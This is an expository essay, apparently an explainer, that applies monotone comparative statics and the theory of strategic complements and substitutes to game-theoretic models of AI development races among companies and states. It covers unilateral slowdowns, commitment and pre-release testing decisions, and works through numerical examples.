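# When a policy's effect on an AI race has a sure sign: monotone comparative statics and strategic complements

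## The question and the models it is asked of

In an AI race, several developers, whether companies or states, advance AI capabilities at the same time, and each gains by being ahead. Going faster tends to reduce safety. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that testing, security work and research into a system's likely effects take money and time, and that losing time is especially harmful to a company when arriving first is worth a lot.

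Much of the policy debate is about whether total risk falls when one developer slows down, or whether its rivals offset the slowdown. Anthropic argued in its 2026 safety policy that a pause by one developer could leave the world less safe if others pressed on with weak safeguards. But its chief executive also argues, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), that good practice at one company prompts others to match it, and he grants that a leading company speeds up the whole field. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies accepted, in a petition they signed, that no lab is in a position to slow down alone.

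Economists study such questions with game-theoretic models, which also give conflicting results. Monotone comparative statics is the branch of economic theory that studies when a model's structure determines the direction of an effect, regardless of the exact functions the modeller chose.

### The parts of a race model

The players are the developers. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) has two firms. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) mostly uses three labs, and an early model, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), allows any number of teams.

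Speed is the effort a developer puts into advancing capability. Gan measures it as the share of a lab's computing power that goes to capability research. Fudenberg and Koh use a number from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), which a firm can change at any moment.

The models treat safety differently. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, each team picks a safety level between 0 and 1, and its score in the race is its capability minus that level, so more safety means less speed. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a safety threshold rises at a steady pace whatever the firms do. Gan's model fixes safety research at 5 percent of each lab's computing power, and safety knowledge builds up over the months.

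The models also include a prize and a rule that turns speeds into chances of winning it. In Gan's model, labs compete for commercial leadership, and each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a given rival by the same factor, which compounds to 2.5 over a year. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), two countries choose between racing and a moratorium. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 minus the winner's advantage, so how bad losing is and how likely it is are separate parameters.

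The last part is the chance of disaster, and models differ on what causes it and whom it harms. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, it depends only on the winning team's safety level. In Fudenberg and Koh's, the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that disaster strikes if it has not struck yet, depends on how far the more advanced firm is past the safety threshold, and one disaster ends both firms' profits. Gan adds up the hazard rates of all the labs, and a catastrophe at any one of them wipes out everyone's stakes. In *To regulate or not* (2019), by contrast, a developer that skips precautions risks only its own winnings, so its rivals have one less reason to care how careless it is.

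### Best replies and equilibrium

A payoff is a number for how well an outcome serves a developer once prize, cost and danger are all counted. Take two developers, A and B, who each choose a speed between 0 and 6. Write a for A's speed and b for B's, and let A's payoff be

U = 12a − a² − ab.

The first term in A's payoff is the value of progress, the second is a cost that rises ever more steeply with speed, and the third is the value A loses because B is crowding the same market. B's payoff has the same form with the letters swapped.

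A's best reply is the speed that gives A the highest payoff for a given speed of B. If B goes at 2, A's payoff is 10a − a², which peaks at a = 5 with a value of 25. If B goes at 4, A's payoff is 8a − a², which peaks at a = 4 with a value of 16. In general, A's best reply to a speed b is (12 − b)/2.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per player, in which each player's choice is a best reply to the others. Here that happens when both developers go at 4. If A alone moved to 3 or 5, its payoff would fall from 16 to 15, and the same holds for B. Each would get 18 if both went at 3, but either could then gain by speeding up. Axios sees this prisoner's dilemma in the labs' position.

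Now suppose A makes a unilateral commitment, which is a binding and visible promise to go at 2 whatever B does. B's best reply is 5, which offsets only part of A's slowdown.

### The older method for finding the direction of an effect

Comparative statics is the study of how choices or equilibria change when a condition of the model changes. One way to do it is to solve the model and see how the solution changes. Armstrong and colleagues can do this when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, which measures how much capability matters relative to risk-taking. Winning rather than losing is worth the safety level s times the enmity e, which measures how much a team minds a rival's success. The loss is the extra danger in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one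 case in n when there are n teams. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), as long as this is below 1. With e and μ both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, it is 80 percent.

Most models do not solve so neatly. As Strulovici and Weber, in *Generalized Monotonicity Analysis*, recount, the standard tool apart from direct computation was long the implicit function theorem. Consider one decision-maker who chooses x, where t is a condition outside its control, such as a tax or the price of chips. The payoff is U(x,t). At a peak in the interior of the range, a small change in x neither helps nor hurts, so the marginal gain is zero:

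U_x(x,t) = 0.

Subscripts stand for derivatives. When t changes, x has to move so that the marginal gain stays at zero. Differentiating the condition with respect to t gives U_xx · dx/dt + U_xt = 0, and therefore

dx/dt = −U_xt / U_xx.

The denominator U_xx measures how the marginal gain changes as x rises. If U is strictly concave in x, meaning that each further unit of x adds less than the one before, U_xx is negative and cancels the minus sign. The response then has the same sign as U_xt, so the choice rises with t exactly when t raises the marginal gain from x. The denominator affects only the size of the response. In the example above, with B's speed as t, U_xx is −2 and U_xt is −1, so the slope of A's reply is −1/2, meaning that A slows by half a unit for every unit by which B speeds up.

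*Microeconomic Theory Lecture Notes* (Sarver, 2023) states that the method requires a solution for every t, a payoff that can be differentiated twice, strict concavity, and an optimum away from the edges of the range. Races can violate each of the last three conditions. A lab deciding whether to release a model or hold it back has only two options, so its payoff can't be differentiated with respect to that choice. When Gan requires every lab to put 25 percent of its computing power into safety, the labs raise capability research to its ceiling of 75 percent, where a slightly stronger motive to race doesn't change the amount of research they do. Concavity also fails in Gan's model. If the period of rapid progress lasts nine months instead of 18, the first-order condition can hold at 50 percent research even though the payoff is at a local minimum there, and a lab would gain by going either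 much slower or much faster.

Concavity can also be unnecessary. In Sarver's example, a monopolist's costs change. Only the cost function enters U_xt, so the sign does not depend on demand, yet guaranteeing concavity requires restrictions on the demand curve that Sarver considers unrealistic. When those restrictions fail, the formula can give the wrong sign at some points, but the firm would never choose those points because they are not maxima. The direction of the effect still holds across the true maxima, so later theory could replace concavity with weaker conditions. Some of these, such as single crossing, are ordinal, meaning they use only the ranking of options.

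Games add a further demand, because every player's optimum shifts the others'. Suppose a policy acts on A alone and would move A's speed by d if B stood still. B replies, A answers the reply, and so on, and the new equilibrium has A's speed changed by

d / (1 − r_A r_B),

where r_A and r_B are the slopes of the two replies. With slopes of −1/2 the denominator is 3/4 and the rivalry enlarges the effect by a third. If the product of the slopes exceeded 1, the equilibrium would move in the opposite direction to d, even with both payoffs perfectly concave. At exactly 1 the formula breaks down. Strulovici and Weber state the general requirement: one must be able to invert the matrix of derivatives of all the players' conditions, so that the equilibrium is locally unique and one can follow it as the policy changes.

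Even then, the calculation follows one equilibrium and leaves out any others. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a small game in which two developers are either always safe or always unsafe. Two safe developers earn 59 each. An unsafe developer facing a safe rival earns 121.6 multiplied by its chance of avoiding disaster. When the disaster risk of unsafe play is below about 0.515, the only equilibrium has both developers unsafe. When it is above about 0.921, the only equilibrium has both safe. Between those values, both patterns are equilibria, so raising the risk from 0.4 to 0.7 makes mutual safety possible but doesn't guarantee it. Fudenberg and Koh find a similar middle band, in which racing and holding back can each be a best reply.

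### Convenient functions and sure signs

Modellers choose functions that make their models solvable. Fudenberg and Koh say they chose exponential profits to simplify the analysis, since the moving safety threshold is then the only thing that makes one date differ from another. Armstrong and colleagues draw capabilities from a uniform distribution and subtract safety linearly. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has two identical players, "as is standard" for such races. These choices are reasonable, because a solved model shows that a mechanism can work and lets readers check each step. But no one has measured the shape of the relationship between a developer's payoff and its rival's speed in a race to transformative AI, so any policy conclusion that depends on that shape rests on an assumption made for convenience.

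A change to the example shows how little it takes. Keep the two developers but let A's payoff be

U = 32 + 4a − a² + ab − 8b,

with B's again the mirror image. B's speed still hurts A, but it hurts less when A is fast too, so the costly thing is to be left behind. The equilibrium is the same as before: both go at 4 and both get 16. An observer who saw only that equilibrium could not tell the two games apart. Yet the best reply is now (4 + b)/2, and if A commits to 2, B slows to 3 instead of speeding up to 5. Economists call the speeds strategic substitutes in the first game and strategic complements in the second.

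An effect has a sure sign if its direction is the same for every function that satisfies the stated conditions. For example, if B's speed lowers A's marginal gain from speed, then A's speed falls when B's rises, whatever the exact curves. Whether real developers meet this condition is an empirical question, but answering it is usually easier than guessing a whole function.

Many published results have no sure sign. In Gan's calibrated cases, total risk rises with each added lab from one to five, even when each lab's speed can fall, but Gan calls this a numerical result, not a theorem. Suppose one of N labs slows down slightly, near the point where all labs are alike. Its rivals slow down too if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value a surviving lab keeps without winning, and they speed up if it is less. For three labs the threshold is 3, exactly the ratio Gan's baseline assumes,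 so the local response is zero, and a slightly different assumption about the prize would make rivals slow down or speed up. In the model of *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), more resources per firm always bring advanced AI sooner, but their effect on the risk of doom changes sign at a critical market size.

### Four effects of one commitment

The question "Does it help if one developer slows down?" covers the effects on the rival's speed, total speed, the risk of disaster, and the payoff of the developer that promised to slow down. These four effects can differ in sign, and the two versions of the example, with A committing to a speed of 2, show them separately.

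| | Before the commitment | After, first payoffs | After, second payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's speed | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Total speed | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Speed of the faster developer | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| A's payoff | 16 | 10 | 18 |

Total speed falls in both versions, although B speeds up in the first and slows down in the second. If risk grows with total speed, A's commitment therefore lowers it in both. But if risk depends on whoever is furthest ahead, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, A's restraint raises it under the first payoffs, because B responds by speeding up to 5.

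Speed and risk can also move in opposite directions. In Gan's model, slowing down reduces risk because safety knowledge accumulates in the meantime. Without that learning, delay only adds months of exposure to dangerous systems, so in Gan's calibration a slower race is riskier. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the labs race faster, but the chance of catastrophe drops from 75 to about 54 percent.

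The size of a policy's effect matters as well as its sign. In Gan's model, when one of the three labs cuts its research almost to nothing, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. Every change is in the favourable direction, but the same limit imposed on all three labs would bring the chance down to 6 percent.

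A developer would make the promise freely only if doing so raised its own payoff. Under the second payoffs, A gains by binding itself, because B's slowdown is worth more to A than the speed A gives up. Under the first, A loses more than a third of its payoff, so a government that wanted the commitment would have to compel A or pay it. Even when the promise benefits A, something has to keep A to it, because once B has slowed to 3, A's best reply is 3.5, well above the 2 it promised.

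## A developer commits to go slower and its rival replies

Whether B speeds up or slows down after A binds itself depends on a distinction that the economists Jeremy Bulow, John Geanakoplos and Paul Klemperer drew while studying firms that sell in more than one market. Their working paper, *Multimarket Oligopoly*, appeared in 1983 and the final version in 1985. They arrived at the distinction through a paradox in which better conditions in one market lower a firm's total profit.

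### How good news can lower a profit

Harks and von Falkenhausen (2016), in *Robust Quantitative Comparative Statics for a Multimarket Paradox*, restate the example with its numbers. One firm sells in two markets. In market 1 it has no competitor and can sell any quantity at a price of 50. In market 2 it faces a rival, and the price is 200 minus the total quantity sold there. Each firm's production cost is half the square of its total output, so each extra unit costs more than the last. In equilibrium the firm sells nothing in market 1, both firms sell 50 units in market 2, and each makes a profit of 3,750.

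Then the price in market 1 rises to 55. The firm sells 8 units there, which raises the cost of its next unit, so it cuts its sales in market 2 from 50 to 47. The rival raises its own from 50 to 51. The rival's profit rises to 3,901.5, while the firm's falls to 3,721.5. If the rival had stayed at 50, the firm could have earned 3,768.75, so the higher price hurt the firm only because the rival replied. The rival's extra unit lowers the price of everything the firm sells in market 2 by 1, which costs the firm more than it gains from the higher price in market 1.

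The loss here is under 1 percent. Harks and von Falkenhausen prove that with two firms it can't exceed 6.25 percent if prices fall in a straight line as quantity rises and marginal costs never fall as output grows. They also give an example where the price function bends downward and the firm loses its whole profit.

### Complements and substitutes

The rival expanded because its marginal profit had gone up. If the firm sells q₁ units in market 2 and the rival sells q₂, the rival's marginal profit is 200 − q₁ − 3q₂. Each unit the firm withdraws raises that marginal profit by 1, so the rival's best reply is to add a third of a unit.

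The same reasoning applies to speeds. Let x₁ and x₂ be the speeds of developers A and B, let W(x₁,x₂) be B's payoff, and let b(x₁) be B's best reply. The derivative W₂ is B's marginal gain from going faster. The cross-derivative W₁₂ measures how that marginal gain changes when A goes faster. If W₁₂ is positive, speeds are strategic complements for B, and if it is negative they are strategic substitutes. The implicit function theorem then gives the slope of B's reply:

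b′(x₁) = −W₁₂ / W₂₂.

As before, the slope has the same sign as the cross-derivative. In the market example, W₁₂ is −1 and W₂₂ is −3, so the slope is −1/3.

W₁, which measures whether A's speed hurts or helps B overall, does not appear in the formula. A rival can therefore suffer badly from A's speed and still speed up when A slows, although people often assume that such a rival will relax. In the earlier numerical example, A's payoff is 12x₁ − x₁² − x₁x₂ in the substitutes game and 32 + 4x₁ − x₁² + x₁x₂ − 8x₂ in the complements game. B's speed hurts A in both games, but A's best reply falls as B speeds up in the first and rises in the second. If the last term, −8x₂, is removed from the complements game, B's speed helps A near the equilibrium, but A's best reply is still (4 + x₂)/2 because the removed term didn't depend on A's own speed.

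A shared danger can drop out of the reply in the same way. In Gan's model, each lab suffers from its rivals' research because it adds to the common hazard. But a lab's chance of surviving is a product of one factor per lab. Taking logarithms, which leaves the best choice where it was, turns the product into a sum, and a rival's part of the sum has no effect on the lab's own marginal gain. Only the contest for the commercial prize ties one lab's best speed to another's. If p is a lab's chance of winning, Π the prize and B the value a surviving lab keeps anyway, the contest's contribution to the lab's motive to go faster is proportional to

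Πp(1 − p) / (B + Πp).

A lab's incentive to hurry is small when its chance of winning, p, is close to zero or close to one. With a prize three times the value B, the incentive peaks at p = 1/3. When a rival slows, p rises, which strengthens the incentive for a lab below the peak and weakens it for a lab above the peak. A rival's slowdown can therefore lead a laggard to speed up and a leader to slow down.

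*Multimarket Oligopoly* reports that both complements and substitutes can arise whether firms choose prices or quantities. Quantities are substitutes in the two-market example, where the demand curve is a straight line, but they can be complements when demand has a constant elasticity, meaning that a 1 percent price rise always cuts sales by the same percentage.

### What the reply does to risk

Let R(x₁,x₂) be the risk of disaster. If A changes its speed slightly and B replies, risk changes by

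dR/dx₁ = R₁ + R₂ b′(x₁).

R₁ is the direct effect of A's speed, and R₂ b′ is the effect that comes through B. Suppose both speeds raise risk, so R₁ and R₂ are positive. If b′ is zero or positive, the sum R₁ + R₂ b′ is sure to be positive, so slowing A lowers risk.

For a large cut in A's speed, we don't need a derivative, and all we need to know about B's reply is its direction. If A slows down while B's speed stays the same, risk falls. If B then replies by going no faster than before, that reply can't raise risk.

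If b′ is negative, the two effects pull against each other. Restraint backfires exactly when

b′(x₁) < −R₁/R₂.

Suppose risk is R = x₁ + 3x₂, so a unit of B's speed adds three times as much risk as a unit of A's, and A cuts its speed by 1. If B's response has a slope of +0.5, B slows by 0.5 and risk falls by 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. If the slope is −0.5, B speeds up by 0.5 and risk rises by 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. The threshold is a slope of −1/3, at which B replaces only a third of the speed A gives up, yet risk is unchanged.

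A careful developer's restraint is easier to undo than a careless one's because its ratio R₁/R₂ is lower. If A were the dangerous developer, with R = 3x₁ + x₂, B would have to add more than three units of speed for every unit A gave up before risk rose. When only total speed matters, the ratio is 1, so B would have to add more speed than A cut. When risk depends only on the fastest developer's speed and A slows down from a tie, R₁ is zero, so any negative slope in B's response raises risk.

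The slope can also change as the cut deepens. In Gan's model, two labs cut their research from 50 to 35 percent of computing power when a third lab all but stops. If the third lab commits to 10 percent instead, its rivals go down only to 46, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 68 percent. If it commits to 5 percent, they go down to 44 and the chance falls to 65. Averaged over the whole cut, the slope is about 0.1 when the third lab goes to 10 percent and 0.3 when it all but stops, but at the starting point it is zero. Each lab there has a one-in-three chance of winning the prize, and the motive to race is strongest at those odds. As the restrained lab falls out of contention, each rival's chance rises towards one half and the contest's contribution to that motive shrinks by about a tenth. A regulator who tried a small restriction first and saw no reply would therefore underestimate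 the effect of a large one.

Even so, a small slowdown by rivals is a weak substitute for putting them under the same rule. Gan finds that in all three cases, one lab's restraint achieves between 27 and 30 percent of the risk reduction that the same limit would bring if it bound every lab.

### Whether the promise pays

When A commits to a slightly different speed, its payoff U changes at the rate U₁ + U₂b′, where b′ is the slope of B's reply. At a Nash equilibrium, A's speed is already its best given B's, so U₁ is zero and only U₂b′ remains. If B's speed hurts A, U₂ is negative, so A gains by committing to go slightly slower when speeds are complements for B (b′ > 0) and slightly faster when they are substitutes (b′ < 0).

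If A commits to 3.9 in the complements game, just below the equilibrium speed of 4, it loses 0.01 by leaving its best speed. B responds by slowing by 0.05, which gains A about 0.2, twenty times the loss. A loses progressively more as its commitment moves further from the equilibrium speed, and eventually the net gain disappears. Each game therefore has a commitment that is best for A.

| | Substitutes game | Complements game |
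|---|---|---|
| A's most profitable commitment (4 before) | 6 | 2 |
| B's reply (4 before) | 3 | 3 |
| Total speed (8 before) | 9 | 5 |
| A's payoff (16 before) | 18 | 18 |
| B's payoff (16 before) | 9 | 25 |

In the complements game, restraint by A serves both A and the public, at least up to a point, because it lowers total speed and raises A's payoff. But B gains more than A does, so each developer would rather have the other commit to restraint first, and both may wait. In the substitutes game, each developer is tempted to be the first to commit to full speed, and if both do it at once, each earns zero.

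If speeds are strategic substitutes, a safety-minded developer might want to go faster to slow down a more dangerous rival. Extra speed by A lowers risk exactly when b′ is below −R₁/R₂, which is also the condition under which restraint backfires. Anyone who defends staying at the frontier for this reason is therefore making a claim about how much the rival would slow down in response.

### Fudenberg and Tirole's classification

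Developers rarely commit to a speed directly. They buy chips, build data centres or sign contracts, which change how fast they will want to go later. Fudenberg and Tirole (1984), in *The Fat-Cat Effect, the Puppy-Dog Ploy, and the Lean and Hungry Look*, classified such moves by whether they make the investor tougher or softer in later competition, and whether that competition involves strategic complements or substitutes.

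The investment's effect through A's rival, B, is the product of three terms: how the investment changes A's later speed, how B responds to that speed, and how B's speed affects A. When B's speed harms A, the signs multiply as follows, where "more" and "less" are relative to what A would choose if B's behaviour were fixed.

| | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Investment makes A tougher | Puppy dog: invest less | Top dog: invest more |
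| Investment makes A softer | Fat cat: invest more | Lean and hungry look: invest less |

*Jean Tirole* (2014), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to Tirole's Nobel prize, works through an example with prices. If a firm invests to lower its production cost, it will want to charge less, and since prices are usually strategic complements, its competitor will charge less too. The firm therefore does better to stay somewhat inefficient and keep prices high, which is known as the "puppy dog" strategy.

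A large order of chips is a tough investment for an AI developer. The developer should order more than it otherwise would if speeds are strategic substitutes, and less if they are strategic complements. A contract that lets an outside evaluator veto each release makes the developer softer. If speeds are complements, this is a "fat cat" investment, and rivals respond by easing off, which offsets part of the developer's loss from the contract. If speeds are substitutes, the developer has a reason to keep such a contract weak.

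The advice changes if the aim is to keep a competitor out. *The Fudenberg-Tirole Taxonomy*, an economist's lecture page, gives the example of the electronics company Philips deciding in 1982 whether to build a compact disc pressing plant in the United States. Under the "top dog" strategy, Philips would build a big plant to keep Sony out. A potential entrant decides whether to enter by whether its total profit would be positive, which is not what determines an established rival's reply. Any investment that makes the incumbent tougher lowers the entrant's profit, whether actions are complements or substitutes. *Multimarket Oligopoly* uses this difference to explain why it disagrees with earlier research, which studied potential entrants and stressed excess capacity. Established competitors have reason to underinvest when their actions are complements.

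When a leading AI developer slows down, existing rivals might slow down too, but the slowdown can also make the race attractive to a company or state that had stayed out of it. The formula for dR/dx₁ takes the number of developers as given, so any risk from a new entrant must be added separately.

### Why the commitment must be visible and hard to reverse

B can respond to A's slowdown only if B observes it. Suppose A slows to 2 in the complements game and B doesn't notice. B stays at 4, and A's payoff drops from 16 to 12 instead of rising to 18. Risk still falls if A's speed was dangerous, but A's own payoff no longer gives it a reason to slow down.

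A's commitment must be hard to reverse as well as visible. Otherwise, B can foresee that A would go back up to 3.5 once B had slowed to 3. B would then choose 3.75, A's best reply to that would be 3.875, and continuing this reasoning leads both back to 4. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, economists once assumed that an entrant would expect an established firm to keep its output unchanged after entry, without explaining why the firm would do so. Avinash Dixit's 1980 work removed that assumption by allowing only threats and promises that a firm would want to carry out when the time came. Investments in plant or research commit a firm because they are irreversible and change what is profitable later. Prices and quantities commit it much less because they are easy to change.

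By that standard, a lab that promises to leave its chips idle is less committed than one that never ordered them. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026, is an even weaker commitment on speed. Gan points out that it sets up safety controls and audits but has no penalties, doesn't require the companies to publish audit results and doesn't mention how fast they develop AI.

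In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals can see a firm's internal progress only after it deploys the result. A longer lag lets the firm build a bigger lead before its rival responds, which makes breaking a slowdown more tempting.

Some proposals tie the promise to what others do. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends pauses in which a lab moves its staff to alignment and product work, then resumes training if its example doesn't lead others to pause. Here A promises a rule for answering B instead of a fixed speed, so the commitment isn't unilateral in the sense used so far. The difference can be large when speeds are substitutes. If A promises a speed of 3 in the substitutes game whatever B does, B goes at 4.5 and A earns 13.5. If A instead commits to match B's speed, B's payoff becomes 12x₂ − 2x₂², which is highest at 3, and both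 earn 18. But A has to keep to the rule even though its best reply to 3 is 4.5, and it has to be able to observe B's speed. Irving concedes that it isn't necessarily easier to persuade a company to adopt such a pause than a plain one, since the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' motives, and companies tend not to.

### "Others will follow" and "others will fill the gap"

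Both slogans are claims about b′, and both are less specific than they sound.

"Others will follow" means that b′ is positive. On September 12, 2026, the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). This seems to support the claim, but the labs matched only each other's statements. The headline of ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) added that putting the agreement into practice is harder, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* warned that the companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

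Even if all four had really slowed down, the slope could not have been inferred from it. The Council on Foreign Relations attributes the alarm to a series of incidents and to new warnings from researchers, which every lab could see. Such news changes each developer's best speed directly. Suppose that in the substitutes game it lowers the value of progress from 12 to 9 per unit of speed for both developers. Both then slow from 4 to 3, although each would have sped up if only the other had slowed. Estimating b′ requires a case in which something changed A's speed without changing B's circumstances.

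Amodei hopes that competitors will match good safety practices, but labs could copy each other's testing while still racing. He also admits that a leading company speeds up the whole field. If this is right for small changes in both directions, a leader that slowed down would slow the field too, instead of leaving a gap for others to fill.

"Others will fill the gap" covers at least three different predictions. If rivals carry on as before, b′ is zero and restraint still removes the risk that came from A's own speed, so showing that rivals won't stop is not enough to argue against a pause. If rivals speed up by less than the threshold R₁/R₂ for each unit A gives up, restraint still helps, but by less. It makes things worse only if they speed up by more than the threshold. An opponent of a pause therefore has to argue that the slope is large and negative, or that the rival is so much more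 dangerous than A that even a small negative slope makes restraint harmful.

There is one exception to this, and Anthropic's argument seems to depend on it. The company worried that others would press on with weak safeguards, which by itself describes a slope of zero. In that case, a pause raises risk only if R₁ is negative, meaning that more speed from A makes the world safer when B's speed stays the same. This can happen if the danger depends on who wins, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Suppose A and B are equally likely to win, and the chance of disaster is 10 percent if A wins and 30 percent if B does. The overall risk is 20 percent. If A slows down and its chance of winning drops to a quarter, the risk rises to 25 percent, even though B hasn't changed its speed. Slowing down may also make A's own system safer, and R₁ is negative only if that benefit is smaller than the harm from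 making B more likely to win.

When R₁ is negative, strategic complements no longer guarantee that restraint helps. B must also slow down enough in response, which means the slope of its reply must exceed −R₁/R₂, now a positive number. A developer that believes it is the safest in the race can therefore refuse to pause alone and still favour a pause that others join, without contradicting itself. This position depends on the developer actually being safer, a claim that deserves at least as much scrutiny as the predictions about its rivals.

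If a legal limit binds both A and B, it fixes both speeds at once, so neither developer's reply to the other affects the outcome. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, discusses proposals for legislation that include a speed limit meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves. Developers in other countries would still choose their own speeds, so the limit's overall effect would depend on the slope of their replies.

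## A single developer decides how long to test before release

A developer has trained a system and must decide how many months to test it before release. The formula for the slope of a reply is of little help here because the developer may have only three possible release dates. The developer's payoff may also have several peaks, since an unproductive month of testing can lead to a productive one. The theory of monotone choice does not require derivatives and allows any number of peaks.

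Let x be the months of testing, t a condition the developer doesn't control, and f(x,t) the developer's payoff. The condition might be how dangerous the system is, how many people will use it, or what a rival does. If t is a rival's action, the best x is the developer's best reply, so any assumption about f that makes the best x rise with t also makes the reply slope upwards. The same assumption covers replies that slope downwards if we reverse the scale for t.

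### Comparing sets of best choices

When a payoff has several peaks, two test lengths can tie for best, so "tests longer" needs a definition that covers ties. Economists use the strong set order, in which a set Z is higher than a set Y if, for every y in Y and every z in Z, the smaller of the two numbers belongs to Y and the larger belongs to Z.

Suppose tests of 1 and 3 months are both best before a change. The set of best choices has risen if 3 and 5 months are best afterwards, but not if 2 and 5 months are. In the second case, if we take 3 from the old set and 2 from the new one, the smaller number is 2, which was not among the old best choices. When there is one best choice before and one after, the definition simply compares the two numbers.

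If the set of best testing times rises, neither the shortest nor the longest of them can get shorter. A developer with several equally good options can still choose a shorter test than before. For example, if 1 and 3 months are both best before and after the change, it could switch from 3 months to 1. Sarver gives a strict version of the conditions below that rules this out.

### Increasing differences and Topkis's theorem

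A payoff has increasing differences if the gain from a longer test never shrinks as t rises. In symbols, whenever x′ is longer than x and t′ is higher than t,

f(x′,t) − f(x,t) ≤ f(x′,t′) − f(x,t′).

Where the derivatives exist, increasing differences in x and t is the same as f_xt ≥ 0. Suppose a release after x months of testing earns R(x), and each of n users suffers an expected harm h(x), which falls with testing. The developer must pay for this harm, so its payoff is R(x) − n·h(x). Going from one month to three changes revenue by the same amount whatever n is, but it prevents more harm when there are more users. The payoff therefore has increasing differences in x and n, even if R jumps up and down.

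Donald Topkis published the basic theorem in 1978. For a single choice, if f has increasing differences, the set of best choices rises with t in the strong set order. To prove it, take an x that is best at t and an x′ that is best at a higher t′. If x ≤ x′, there is nothing to show. If x > x′, then

0 ≤ f(x,t) − f(x′,t) ≤ f(x,t′) − f(x′,t′) ≤ 0.

The first inequality holds because x is best at t, the second because of increasing differences, and the third because x′ is best at t′. Since the chain begins and ends at zero, every step is an equality. So x′ is also best at t and x is also best at t′, as the strong set order requires.

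The proof compares payoffs at only two test lengths, so it works for any set of possible lengths, including three fixed dates. It also covers a lab that can only release a model or hold it back. If a rival's longer testing never reduces the lab's gain from holding back, it never leads the lab to release sooner.

The result also holds when payoffs jump. Sarver gives the example of a monopolist that pays a fixed cost only if it produces anything. A testing programme has the same structure when a developer must first hire evaluators and build secure facilities. If a policy lowers the cost of each extra month of testing and doesn't raise the set-up cost, testing can't fall. If the policy makes each month cheaper but adds paperwork at the start, testing could rise or fall, because a developer that would have run a short test may now skip testing.

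### Several safeguards at once

A developer usually chooses more than the length of a test. Suppose a plan consists of the months of testing and the number of outside teams. The join of two plans takes the larger number in each position, and the meet takes the smaller. For the plans (3 months, 2 teams) and (1 month, 5 teams), the join is (3, 5) and the meet is (1, 2). A lattice is a set of plans that contains the join and meet of any two of its members, and a sublattice is a lattice contained in a larger one. The strong set order extends to sets of plans, with the meet replacing the smaller number and the join replacing the larger.

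Not every set of plans is a lattice. If the number of months plus the number of teams can't exceed 6, both plans are feasible but their join is not. Barthel and Sabarwal (2017) note in *Directional Monotone Comparative Statics* that a larger budget doesn't even give a higher set of options in the strong set order, so choices under a budget need other methods.

A payoff is supermodular in the plan if, for any two plans x and x′,

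f(x ∧ x′, t) + f(x ∨ x′, t) ≥ f(x,t) + f(x′,t),

where ∧ marks the meet and ∨ the join. With derivatives, this means that raising one part of the plan never lowers the marginal gain from another part. Topkis's theorem for several choices adds this condition. If the plans form a lattice, and f is supermodular in x and has increasing differences in x and t, the set of best plans rises with t. The proof has one more step than before:

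0 ≤ f(x,t) − f(x ∧ x′,t) ≤ f(x ∨ x′,t) − f(x′,t) ≤ f(x ∨ x′,t′) − f(x′,t′) ≤ 0.

Supermodularity gives the second inequality and increasing differences the third.

An example of Sarver's shows why increasing differences alone are not enough. Let x be the amount of testing, y the amount of monitoring after release, and t the danger of the system, and let the payoff be

3tx + (2 + t)y − (x + y)² − x² − y².

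More danger raises the marginal gain from both testing and monitoring. But the term −(x + y)² means that more of one lowers the marginal gain from the other, as happens when both catch the same flaws. When t goes from 1 to 2, testing rises from 0.5 to 1.33 and monitoring falls from 0.5 to 0.33, because the extra testing lowers the marginal gain from monitoring by more than the danger raises it.

Real safeguards can replace or reinforce each other. A filter is a substitute for a test if it blocks the same requests the test would have revealed. But a test that shows engineers where to aim the filter makes the filter more valuable. We can conclude that a more dangerous system gets more of both only when the safeguards reinforce each other.

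### Conditions that use only rankings

Increasing differences is a condition on the size of gains. Taking the logarithm of every payoff changes those sizes but not the best test length. Ordinal conditions use only the ranking of options, so they still hold after this or any other increasing transformation of the payoff. The transformation can even differ across values of t, as long as it doesn't depend on the choice itself.

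Single crossing is the ordinal counterpart of increasing differences. It requires that, for every x′ > x and t′ > t, if the longer test x′ is at least as good as x at t, it is also at least as good at t′, and if it is strictly better at t, it is also strictly better at t′. A positive gain from a longer test may shrink as t rises, as long as it stays positive.

Suppose a safe release is worth 100 and an unsafe release is worth nothing. For the less dangerous of two systems, a short test gives a 50 percent chance of a safe release and a long test gives an 80 percent chance. For the more dangerous system, the chances are 5 percent with a short test and 20 percent with a long one.

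| Expected payoff | Less dangerous system | More dangerous system |
|---|---|---|
| Short test | 50 | 5 |
| Long test | 80 | 20 |
| Gain from the long test | 30 | 15 |

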